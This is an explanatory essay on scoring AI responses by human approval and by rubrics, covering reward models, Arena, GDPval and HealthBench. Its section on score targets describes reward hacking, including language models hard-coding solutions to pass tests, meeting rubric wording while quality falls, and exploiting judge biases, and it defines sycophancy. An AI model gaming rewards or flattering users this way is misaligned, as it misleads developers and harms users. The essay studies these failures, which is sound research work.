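# Human approval and rubrics as measures of whether AI responses fit their situation

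## How an AI response gets a score, and what it means for it to fit

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on how developers refine such models, includes an example. When prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", an unrefined model supplies George W. Bush's name, then continues with the governor of Florida, an act on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. A model with further training gives the name, adds the dates of his two terms, and stops.

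That further training needs some way to tell a better response from a worse one. A program can check the answer to a sum, but a letter to a landlord or advice about a job offer has no right answer to check against. Developers commonly score such responses by whether people like them, which is human approval, or by checking them against a list of written criteria, called a rubric. Both are meant to measure whether a response suits its situation, which is harder to measure directly.

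### What fit means

Fit is how well a response suits the person, the stakes, the timing and the facts of the case. Suppose a cat has stopped eating, and on Friday its owner asks an assistant whether the vet can wait until Monday. The owner needs a blunt warning that delay could kill the cat. Now suppose the owner waited, the cat died, and the owner asks whether anything could have saved it. The same warning is still true, but it can no longer prevent the death, and it may hurt the owner.

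*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants its assistant Claude to behave, discusses a case of this kind, in which someone's pet has died of a preventable illness. Claude should not necessarily claim that nothing could have been done. It could point out that hindsight gives a clarity the owner lacked at the time, and that grief reflects how much the owner cared. So the timing changes what a fitting response emphasises, but the facts still limit what it may assert. The same document describes a patient who wants to explore a difficult diagnosis without hearing how likely a treatment is to succeed. Another patient with the same diagnosis might want that number first. The stakes also determine how much checking and caution a response needs. Debt advice needs more of both than a film recommendation, because bad debt advice can lead to someone losing their home rather than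 wasting an evening.

A response can please a user without fitting their situation. The owner of the sick cat would probably like to hear that Monday is soon enough, but saying so to please them would be sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests.

Developers cannot measure fit directly, so they use proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for the quality they care about. The two scoring methods produce different proxies.

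### Scoring by what people choose

The first route starts with comparisons. A model that has already learned to answer questions writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. (Some schemes collect ratings instead, say from 1 to 5, and products often collect a thumbs-up.) Thousands of these choices make up a dataset, but people are too slow and expensive to judge every response a model writes during training. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number.

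The usual link between those numbers and human choices is the Bradley–Terry formula. If the reward model gives response A the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a person picks A. With scores of 4 and 1, the probability rises to about 0.95. In training, the reward model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. In the first example, the penalty is about 0.31 if the person picked A and about 1.31 if the person picked B. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average penalty over the whole dataset.

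The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability, 0.73, as scores of 2 and 1, so a reward model's score doesn't show on its own whether a response is good enough. The underlying data have the same limitation, because a person who must choose between two bad responses still has to mark one as better.

In the last step, the language model writes several responses to each of many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's internal settings to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score if the language model drifts too far from the starting model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

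A single overall verdict is simple to collect and lets people judge a response by whatever they care about, but it doesn't record what that was. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) points out that one overall score obscures how annotators reached it, including any trade-offs they made between qualities. A reward model has to infer those criteria and trade-offs from the responses people preferred.

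### Scoring by written criteria

In the second route, someone first sets out the reasons for a score as criteria in a rubric. A judge, normally a language model in this field, then decides whether the response meets each criterion. The overall score is typically the weighted share of criteria met.

Lambert reproduces a rubric for a prompt in which a museum curator wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibit on ancient mysteries. It has ten criteria. One requires exactly five distinct artifacts, another requires each to come from a different culture and time period, and both are tagged "Hard Rule". The rubric also includes broader "Principles", such as avoiding unnecessary or irrelevant details. A judge can check the number of artifacts by counting, but another hard rule requires the response to convey intrigue and mystery, which is a matter of judgment, so even a detailed rubric leaves some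 of the decision to whoever applies it.

Developers often have a language model write a new rubric for each training prompt, sometimes with a reference answer to work from. Lambert quotes one set of instructions, for science questions, that calls for 7 to 20 items, with weights from 1 to 5 for things a good answer should do and negative weights for common pitfalls.

This second route still depends on human taste. Someone decides what belongs on the list and how much each item counts, and the judge then applies those decisions to responses that person never saw. A judge can also give an overall verdict without a list. This rubric-free judgement is a useful check on rubrics because it can catch faults that no criterion mentions.

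### When the score becomes a target

Developers use scores for evaluation and for training. In evaluation, they score a sample of a finished model's responses to compare it with other models or to decide whether to release it. In training, they use the score to change what the model writes next. Rubrics have moved from evaluation to training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes their adoption as training rewards in medicine, science and instruction-following, and notes that researchers have rarely studied how well they resist gaming when used this way.

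A proxy can be good enough for evaluation and still fail in training. If longer responses tend to be better among ordinary responses, because writers who know more have more to say, a score that favours length will rank those responses tolerably well. But a model trained to raise that score will learn to add words whether or not they improve the response. The link between length and quality held for the responses that people had looked at, and training produces different ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as search pressure driving a model towards regions where the proxy extrapolates poorly. The general idea is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

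Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used one large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of responses, optimised language models against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

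They saw this with reinforcement learning and also with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a model writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-$n$ changes nothing inside the model, which shows that mere selection by a proxy is enough to cause trouble. For best-of-$n$ the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the selected responses have moved from the model's ordinary ones (it is the square root of a statistical quantity called the KL divergence), and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the entire gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this form using values of $n$ up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, where it held up.

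Simple random error in the proxies can't explain why the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy that equals true quality plus independent random error, both following a bell curve. If quality and error vary equally and the error averages zero, a response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is on average only 1 point better in true quality. Selecting on this proxy therefore yields half the apparent gain, but it doesn't lower true quality on average. The fall must come from either error that doesn't fit these assumptions or a systematic flaw in the proxy that optimisation can find.

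The experiment used a model in place of people, and its language models were of the GPT-3 generation, so the exact curves may not hold for human raters or newer models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on human choices, with no separate reward model. Training on a proxy can still be useful, since the early part of the curve is a real improvement, but it is hard to know when the improvement has stopped because the proxy itself doesn't show it.

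Reward hacking occurs when optimisation raises a score while the quality it stands for stays the same or falls. *RubricArmor* (2026), following earlier work, uses the term more narrowly, for cases where the true objective gets worse. The standard examples come from outside conversation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) mentions an agent in a racing game that spins in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race, and language models that write hard-coded solutions to pass software tests. Both succeed at the task as the score defines it. Lambert contrasts reward hacking with overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. A reward-hacking model may score very well even on new examples, because the fault is in how the score measures quality.

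Both scoring methods are open to this. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2024), called the reward model "just a vibe check", a proxy for what looks good to human raters, and warned that a language model soon learns to game it. Rubrics use explicit conditions instead, but they have two weaknesses of their own. *RubricArmor* cites work in which models met the literal terms of a rubric while their responses got worse overall, and other work in which models exploited the judge's biases. Better criteria would address the first problem but do little to stop models from exploiting those biases.

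### Who judges, what they can see, and when

A score of 5 out of 7 means little unless the reader knows who judged the response, what they could see, and when they judged it.

Differences between judges matter most once training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) treats reward hacking as a model learning to cater to its training judge, the one whose grades serve as reward. To detect this, it uses a stronger judge from another model family to grade the same responses every 20 training steps. If the training judge is merely lenient, its scores will be higher by a constant amount, so the warning sign is a gap that widens during training. The stronger judge is also a model and may be wrong. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on rubrics for clinical consultation raised the rubric score, but two judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. In dialogue and writing, the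 same two judges preferred the trained model.

The same response may get a different score when the judge knows more about the user. For *Safe for Whom* (2025), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by asking questions that revealed nothing about the user. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. The highly vulnerable clients faced several compounding problems, such as debt, isolation or chronic illness. A language model then rated the safety of each response twice, once for a generic user and once for a user with a given profile. For highly vulnerable users, the rating dropped from 5, "safe", to 3, "somewhat unsafe". For low-vulnerability users, it stayed at 5 or rose to 6. Kempermann and colleagues did not validate their judge against human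 experts, and they trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

The judge with the profile had information that the assistants lacked, so the low rating is a better measure of the danger to the user than of any lapse by the assistant. When Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about the user to the question, the gap did not fully close. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice* (2026), which examines real conversations from four countries in the Global South, builds a profile from each user's own messages and rescores the responses using only the information plausibly available to the model at that point. This is a fairer test of the model, but it will miss any danger the user never mentioned.

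The timing of the judgement also matters. People usually rate a response just after reading it, before they have acted on it. The cat's owner might well approve on Friday of the answer that Monday is soon enough, but think very differently by Tuesday. Waiting for the outcome only partly solves this problem, because a cat can recover despite bad advice, and its owner may then approve of the advice even more.

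## The case for human approval as the measure

Suppose a tenant whose boiler broke nine days ago asks an assistant for a letter to her landlord, and it writes two. One cites the legal deadline for repairs and mentions compensation, while the other is friendly and asks when the engineer is coming. Someone writing criteria for letters of complaint would probably give credit for citing the deadline. The tenant picks the friendly letter because her lease is up for renewal next month and the landlord has been decent so far, neither of which she mentioned in her request.

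People who favour approval as the measure have cases like this in mind. The tenant knows things about her situation that someone writing a rubric for tenants in general can't know, and she draws on them when she chooses, without having to explain them. Her choice can also reflect faults that nobody thought to list. If every sentence of the firm letter is accurate and polite but the whole thing sounds like a threat, she will notice when she reads it.

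Approval also leaves room for disagreement. A neighbour with the same landlord and the same broken boiler, who is moving out anyway, can pick the firm letter without either tenant being mistaken. People can also choose without first settling what makes a letter good. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) see this as a weakness. They reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in, which risks reducing complex, culturally situated ideas to binary choices. A defender of approval can answer that people recognise a good letter long before they agree on a definition of one. That seems right, but the developer still makes some decisions about quality by choosing whom to ask and what to ask them.

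### What training on preferences achieved

Before today's chatbots existed, experiments supported the idea that people can recognise what they can't specify. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs without giving them a formula for success. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which they preferred. A reward model learned from those choices while the program practised. With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. Results on Atari games were more mixed. In Q*bert, the program trained on human choices never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to judge.

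Christiano and colleagues then tested behaviour that had no score. It is unclear how anyone would write a formula that rewards a backflip, but a simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Across the experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the programs did, but they had to keep judging during training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless rallies.

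Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the approach to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, and called the result InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors to write example responses and rank the model's outputs. They tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. The contractors preferred it to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points), and 71% of the time (±4 points) when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to a GPT-3 with 175 billion.

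Some of that gain came from the example responses rather than the rankings. The effect of the rankings is clearer in a comparison with a baseline model trained only on examples, which InstructGPT beat 73.4% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks with instructions. Those models beat the same baseline less than 30% of the time, so the tasks researchers had collected were a poor guide to what customers wanted.

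The contractors valued more than a pleasant manner. On tasks where the response should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT's responses included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3's. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

The 85% is weaker evidence because the people who judged InstructGPT had also supplied its training data, although Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors who had supplied none preferred it at about the same rate. Neither group had written the customers' prompts, so both had to guess what a stranger wanted. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people can recognise quality much more than the claim that users know their own situation best. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the training aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and researchers, rather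 than to "human values".

### Public votes and expert comparisons

Arena, a public website, comes closer to the tenant's case because the person who wanted the answer also judges it. According to Contrary Research, a user enters a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and doesn't count votes cast once the names are shown.

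Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November listed 9.2 million votes on 427 models, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first at 1,527 points (Arena, 2026). Every major AI lab uses the leaderboard, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), and by June the company's paid evaluation service was earning revenue at an annual rate of $100 million.

These points come from the same kind of formula as a reward model's scores, but in different units. On the usual Elo scale, which chess players use, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Gemini 4 Carbon's 7-point lead over the second model therefore implies that voters would prefer it about 51% of the time. They would prefer it to the tenth model, which has 1,501 points, about 54% of the time. So a particular user can learn very little from the order of the top ten about which model would suit them. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026),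 a Chinese news site's weekly summary of the rankings, treated a 4-point gap at the top in mid-November as a tie and noted that the votes reflect subjective preference rather than absolute ability.

The ranking also depends on what people ask for. In the same week, Gemini 4 Carbon came fourth for building web pages, 70 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, which implies that it would lose about 60% of comparisons between the two. Willison quotes a speaker at Meta who complained in 2025 that such leaderboards are often skewed towards uses unlike those of ordinary people in Meta's product. A vote that accurately records what one user wanted can therefore be a poor guide to what other users want.

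Professional work needs expert judges. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test built for OpenAI, contains 1,320 tasks that professionals in 44 occupations based on their own work. For 220 of these tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared unlabelled deliverables from models and human professionals, taking over an hour per comparison on average. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

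The experts could weigh structure, style and relevance as well as correctness, and their written reasons show why an overall judgement is useful. GPT-5 made few accuracy errors and lost mainly because of formatting. More than half of the PDFs it generated contained stray black squares. Someone writing criteria for a financial report might ask for correct totals and a clear summary, but would be unlikely to think of banning black squares. After seeing such faults, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt that told the model to check its layouts, among other things. The squares disappeared, and the model's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Here overall judgements worked well for finding faults, which written instructions could then fix.

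Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71% of the time. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, but Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts. GDPval is still in use in 2026, but the judges aren't always people. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, runs an adapted version, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol in September. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) keeps the blind comparison with an expert's work, but a language model, which is also given a rubric, makes the choice. Three such models agreed with one another 72% to 77% of the time, which doesn't show how often an expert would have made the same choice.

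### Whose approval, and when

"Human approval" covers at least three positions, and an objection that defeats one of them may not touch the others.

Arena votes and thumbs-up buttons record the user's approval at the time. They are easy to collect, and strangers don't have to guess at the user's circumstances. But users can judge a response only by what they know, and they may like it because it flatters them. For *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) read 50 conversations between volunteers and language models. One volunteer, an expert in Italian comics, tested the model until it made something up. In two other conversations, the user chose the response with the most mistakes.

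Developers can remedy raters' ignorance by using trained or expert raters, who are also harder to flatter because the flattery isn't about them. But these raters lack what only the user knows, so an expert in housing law who was shown the tenant's two letters might well choose the firm one. GDPval reduces this problem by putting the full context into each task, but Patwardhan and colleagues concede that in real work it often takes effort to find out the context. Expert time is also expensive, and a developer can't afford an hour of it for every response in a training run.

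The user could instead judge the response later, like the owner of the sick cat on Tuesday, when a pleasing answer may have turned out to be false. The tenant would still have her private knowledge and would also know how the landlord replied. Judging later makes both the ignorance and the flattery objections much weaker, which is why some researchers collect ratings with hindsight. But it is slow, and the tenant never sees what would have happened if she had sent the other letter.

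If she could also see that and every other relevant fact, her approval would be almost the same thing as the response fitting her situation. Nobody can collect that verdict, though, so it works better as a definition of the goal than as a measure. It would also leave out everyone else's interests. A fully informed tenant might be delighted with a letter that invents a sick child to hurry the landlord along. Any measure that relies only on the user's approval has this problem, but independent raters can avoid it if they are told to consider the landlord too.

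### Averaging people who disagree

RLHF usually combines everyone's choices into a single reward model, which matters if approval's main merit is that it lets people disagree. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that combining choices this way erases real differences between people. Their evidence comes from PRISM, a survey in which 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries described in their own words how an AI should behave. The researchers coded each answer for the values the crowdworker wanted or rejected.

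Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached a quarter. The people who asked for it meant different things. Some wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, others wanted every side of a question so they could decide for themselves, and others wanted facts even if they were unpopular. Of the 15% who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% asked for it and 33% rejected it. One person wanted to feel they were talking to a real person, while others found the idea "very creepy". Of those who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% were in favour and 23% against.

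Excluding mixed answers on human-likeness, 131 people were for it and 76 against, so 63% were in favour. If they all voted that way between a warm, chatty response and a plain one, a reward model fitted to the votes with the Bradley–Terry formula would score the chatty response higher by $\ln(131/76)$, or about 0.54. It would learn the same difference if all 207 people were nearly indifferent and each picked the chatty response 63% of the time. The score difference therefore doesn't distinguish a divided population from an undecided one. A language model trained hard against this reward model will move towards chatty responses for everyone, including the 76 people who dislike them.

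Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale add that comparisons leave out the conditions people attach to their wishes, such as the "unless otherwise asked" in a wish that an AI never sound human. This part of the objection is weaker, because a reward model takes the prompt as input along with the response and can learn to score a human tone higher when the prompt asks for one. The harder case is when two people send the same prompt but want different things.

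The survey can't show how often that happens. People wrote whatever came to mind, so the half who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted, and 85% didn't mention human-likeness. Although the disagreements are real, two people with different accounts of truth might still pick the same response to most questions. The coding also depended partly on interpretation. Two human coders reached a kappa of 0.49, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect.

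Defenders of approval can reply that the fault lies in the averaging, and that developers could build reward models for individuals or groups. One simple design scores a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ for a user $u$ as

$$r_u(x, y) = w_{u,1} f_1(x, y) + w_{u,2} f_2(x, y) + \dots$$

where each $f$ measures a feature such as warmth or firmness, and each $w$ is how much this user cares about it. The tenant would have a negative weight on firmness and her neighbour a positive one. This is practical only if a few features are enough, since nobody will make thousands of choices to train a personal model. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) offers some support, having found that a relatively small set of preferences accounts for much of the variation between people. Researchers don't have to guess the features either. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in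 *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to extract them from existing preference data without specifying them in advance.

Whether models already adapt well to individuals is a separate question. Rahman, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *LikeBench* that RLHF produces models that moderately satisfy many users rather than deeply satisfying any one of them. They had models talk with 50 simulated users over ten sessions each. A language model played each user and scored every reply against written scales for qualities such as humour, formality and length. Most models improved little or not at all as the sessions went on. DeepSeek R1 scored 28% higher on likability than Qwen3, even though it recalled fewer facts about the user, and less accurately. Because the users were simulated, these results are better evidence of how to test personalised approval than of what real people would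 like.

Personal reward models would let the tenant and her neighbour each have the letter they want. They would help less with safety restrictions, because a response that one user welcomes may harm somebody else. They could also make flattery worse. In one of the conversations that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale read, a user asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda. A reward model fitted faithfully to that user would learn to penalise correct answers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale mention a proposal for "personalisation within bounds", in which users can adjust a model as long as it stays within certain community rules. That seems the most defensible form of the reply, but it gives up part of the original position, because someone has to set the bounds, and individual users' approval can't settle where they should be.

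## The case for written criteria, and how a rubric is scored

People giving ordinary ratings can use only what they know. The owner of the cat that has stopped eating can tell a kind answer from a brusque one, but may not know that a cat can suffer serious liver damage after a few days without food. A vet knows this, and if the vet writes "tells the owner to see a vet today" as a criterion, a judge can apply that knowledge to thousands of responses that the vet never reads.

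Another vet can read the criterion and dispute it, perhaps arguing that a cat that is still eating a little could safely wait until morning. The two can then change the wording or the weight. A reward model outputs only a number, so they would have no reasons to examine or dispute. Advocates of rubrics care a lot about this difference. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes rubrics as more interpretable and controllable than a single overall score. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, add that developers can choose which qualities to reward, such as safety or the requirements of a particular field.

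A rubric also shows why a response scored badly. Liu, Xu and colleagues give an example in *OpenRubrics* of a prompt that asks for a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs. Two judges without a rubric preferred a response that broke the limit, one for its detail and the other for its vividness. A judge whose rubric listed the limit as a hard rule picked the other response. A developer can learn what to fix from a failed length criterion, but not from an overall grade of 3 out of 5.

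### Turning grades into a score

Rubrics come from education, where a teacher might give separate marks for structure and evidence. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, call this kind of rubric analytic and contrast it with atomic rubrics, in which every criterion is a yes-or-no question. A judge using an atomic rubric decides whether a response does something rather than how well it does it.

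With yes-or-no criteria, the scoring is simple. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for something a good response should do and negative for something it shouldn't. The judge gives a grade $g_k$ of 1 if the criterion holds for the response and 0 if it doesn't. For a negative criterion, a grade of 1 therefore means that the response made the mistake. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* combines the grades as

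$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

A response earns the weight of each positive criterion it meets and the absolute weight of each negative criterion it avoids. Dividing the total by the sum of all the absolute weights gives a score between 0 and 1.

Here is a made-up rubric for the cat owner's question, with the grades of two responses:

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
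|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the owner to see a vet today | +10 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains why a cat that stops eating is in danger | +4 | 1 | 1 |
| Asks whether the cat is drinking | +2 | 0 | 1 |
| Suggests giving the cat a human painkiller | −8 | 0 | 1 |

The absolute weights add up to 24. Response A earns 10 + 4 for what it includes and 8 for avoiding the painkiller, so it scores 22/24, or 0.92. Response B meets every positive criterion but could poison the cat, and scores 16/24, or 0.67. An irrelevant response, such as a lasagne recipe, would score 8/24, or 0.33, because it doesn't mention painkillers.

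That free credit depends on the formula. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, subtracts the weights of any mistakes and divides by the sum of the positive weights alone. Under that rule, A scores 14/16, B scores 8/16 and the lasagne recipe scores 0. Let $S$ be the total after HealthBench's subtraction, $P$ the sum of the positive weights and $N$ the sum of the absolute values of the negative weights. HealthBench's score is $S/P$ and the other rule's is $(S+N)/(P+N)$. Both rise with $S$, so the two rules rank responses to the same prompt in the same order. Averages over many prompts can still differ, because the second rule gives more free credit on prompts with heavy negative weights. The rules give the same score when a rubric has no negative criteria, as in the training data for *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

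### One grade per criterion, or one for the whole response

A judge can instead read the whole rubric and give a single verdict, weighing the criteria itself. In OpenRubrics, for example, the judge reads a rubric and two responses, then picks the better response. Shan and Shao list both approaches for Rubrics as Rewards, a method of training on rubric scores.

Grading item by item lets anyone trace a low score to particular criteria, but the weights are fixed before anyone has seen the response. A grader who gives a single verdict instead can allow for an unusual case, but the verdict hides the trade-offs between criteria, which was one of the complaints about overall ratings.

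Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a rubric improves a single verdict most when the prompt states requirements that a judge could overlook. They tested one commercial model as a judge on ten sets of paired responses from eight benchmarks, with and without rubrics written by another model. The rubrics raised its average accuracy from 64.9% to 71.3%. Accuracy rose from 13.2% to 42.5% on a set that tests precise instructions, but fell from 89.6% to 79.6% on a set of ordinary chat. In a separate comparison on health questions, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 69.9%. The rubrics may have distracted the judge when it could already recognise the better response, although both sets of rubrics came from a model and better ones might have lowered accuracy less.

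### General criteria and criteria for one prompt

Some criteria apply to every response, such as "is factually accurate". Others apply to one prompt, such as "says that paracetamol is poisonous to cats". Shan and Shao treat these as the same kind of thing at different levels of detail, with a constitution at the general end and a rubric for a single prompt at the specific end.

General criteria take little work, since someone writes them only once, and they can cover mistakes that nobody predicted. But they depend on the judge's own knowledge. A judge that doesn't know paracetamol is toxic to cats can't use the criterion "is factually accurate" to catch a response that recommends it for one.

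Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested this with 490 medical questions, each paired with one correct and one false answer. Three judges of differing ability scored the answers with rubrics at three levels of detail. Under the general rubric, success depended heavily on which judge did the scoring, and the differences between judges shrank as the rubrics became more specific. In the most specific rubrics, 79% of the criteria concerned particular facts. When Farrow and colleagues removed those criteria, the share of difficult pairs in which both answers got the same score rose from 3.6% to 39%. The model that wrote the specific rubrics had access to information about the correct answer, which gave those rubrics an unusual advantage.

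Even a rubric for one prompt can't cover what the prompt leaves out, such as the tenant's lease renewal.

### HealthBench

HealthBench, published in 2025, uses rubrics that took a lot of expert time to write. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and the model under test writes the next response in each. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians, who wrote the criteria and weighted them from −10 to +10. Each conversation has about 11 criteria, and a judge model, originally GPT-4.1, grades the response on each criterion separately.

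Most of the criteria apply to only one conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), for example, used HealthBench's method to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries. Of the 41,180 criteria it applied, 85% were specific to one conversation. About 70% were presence-based (met by including something), and the rest were absence-based (met by leaving something out).

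To check the judge, physicians graded 29,511 responses against the consensus criteria, usually with two physicians per response. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report that the physicians split in 22.5% of cases. Of all the physicians' grades, 77% were "met", and two people who marked criteria as met at that rate at random would split in about 35% of cases. The physicians therefore agreed moderately more often than chance would produce.

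Macro-F1 measures the judge's agreement with physicians by averaging its accuracy at identifying "met" and "not met". A judge that always answered "met" would score about 0.44 on these data, despite being right 77% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and Borgohain and Mariathas report that it agreed with physicians roughly as well as physicians agreed with each other, at 55% to 75% for both. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a later Japanese adaptation, reports that several judges scored 0.667 to 0.674 on 52 of the original conversations, below the 0.728 between physicians. The sample is small, but it suggests that not every judge will match physicians' agreement on every set of cases.

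Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physicians disagreed more often when a prompt was ambiguous or left out relevant context, but not when the only uncertainty was medical. The physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases with missing context or ambiguity, compared with 13.4% where the uncertainty was only medical and 13.2% where there was none. Missing context explains only about 3% of the overall variation, so most of the disagreement remains unexplained. But the pattern fits the tenant's case, in that a criterion is harder to apply when the grader doesn't know enough about the person.

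Scores on HealthBench have risen considerably. On OpenAI's chart of older models, GPT-4o scored 32.0% and o3 scored 59.8%. On a harder subset of the conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.0% and o3 scored 31.6%. Developers now also report scores on HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases built on clinicians' own queries. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that this benchmark adjusts scores for length because longer responses can influence automated grading.

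*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, lists a Professional score of 63.4% for Astra, 60.9% for Claude Fable 5, 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI tested the Claude models itself, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Astra's 2.5-point lead is provisional because, according to the change log of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised the model's HealthBench values on 22 September to correct a misconfiguration. These scores also can't be compared with the older ones, because the questions and the judge have changed. Changing the judge alone can move every score. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met than a physician-aligned judge did for all 11 models tested.

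A more serious concern is that a high score may not mean the advice is safe. Farrow and colleagues took o3's responses to 500 HealthBench questions and had another model insert a single clinical error into a copy of each, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction, without tailoring the error to the rubric. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 pairs and judged in 80.3% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet the original and altered responses most often got the same score.

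Farrow and colleagues report the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, counting each tie as half. A rubric that couldn't distinguish the responses would get 0.5. HealthBench got 0.599, meaning the original won about 20 percentage points more often than the altered version. HealthBench Professional, with about two criteria per question, did little better than chance. Rubrics often caught advice to wait when the patient needed urgent care, an error a physician can anticipate. They were much worse at catching wrong doses, since a rubric would need a criterion for every number that might appear in a response.

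These errors were artificial, and a model may make different ones by itself, but the experiment exposes a weakness in the argument from expertise. A physician might notice a dose a hundred times too high when reading the altered response, but would have had to predict that error when writing the rubric beforehand. Adding a criterion for each known type of error helped. In one test, this caught 90.6% of fabricated evidence, but the judge also flagged real studies as fabricated, especially those published after its training data ended. Farrow and colleagues also checked each claim against search results. In pairs the rubric had scored equally, this found about 78% of the inserted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original responses, though some of those claims may have been genuine mistakes.

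### Where the criteria come from

Few developers can hire 262 physicians, and training may require rubrics for tens of thousands of prompts, so developers usually have a language model write the criteria. Farrow and colleagues cite earlier work that found model-written rubrics broad but imprecise, and human-written ones reliable but rigid. Without a reference answer, a model can also only list what it already knows, so its rubric may lack the expertise that justified using one.

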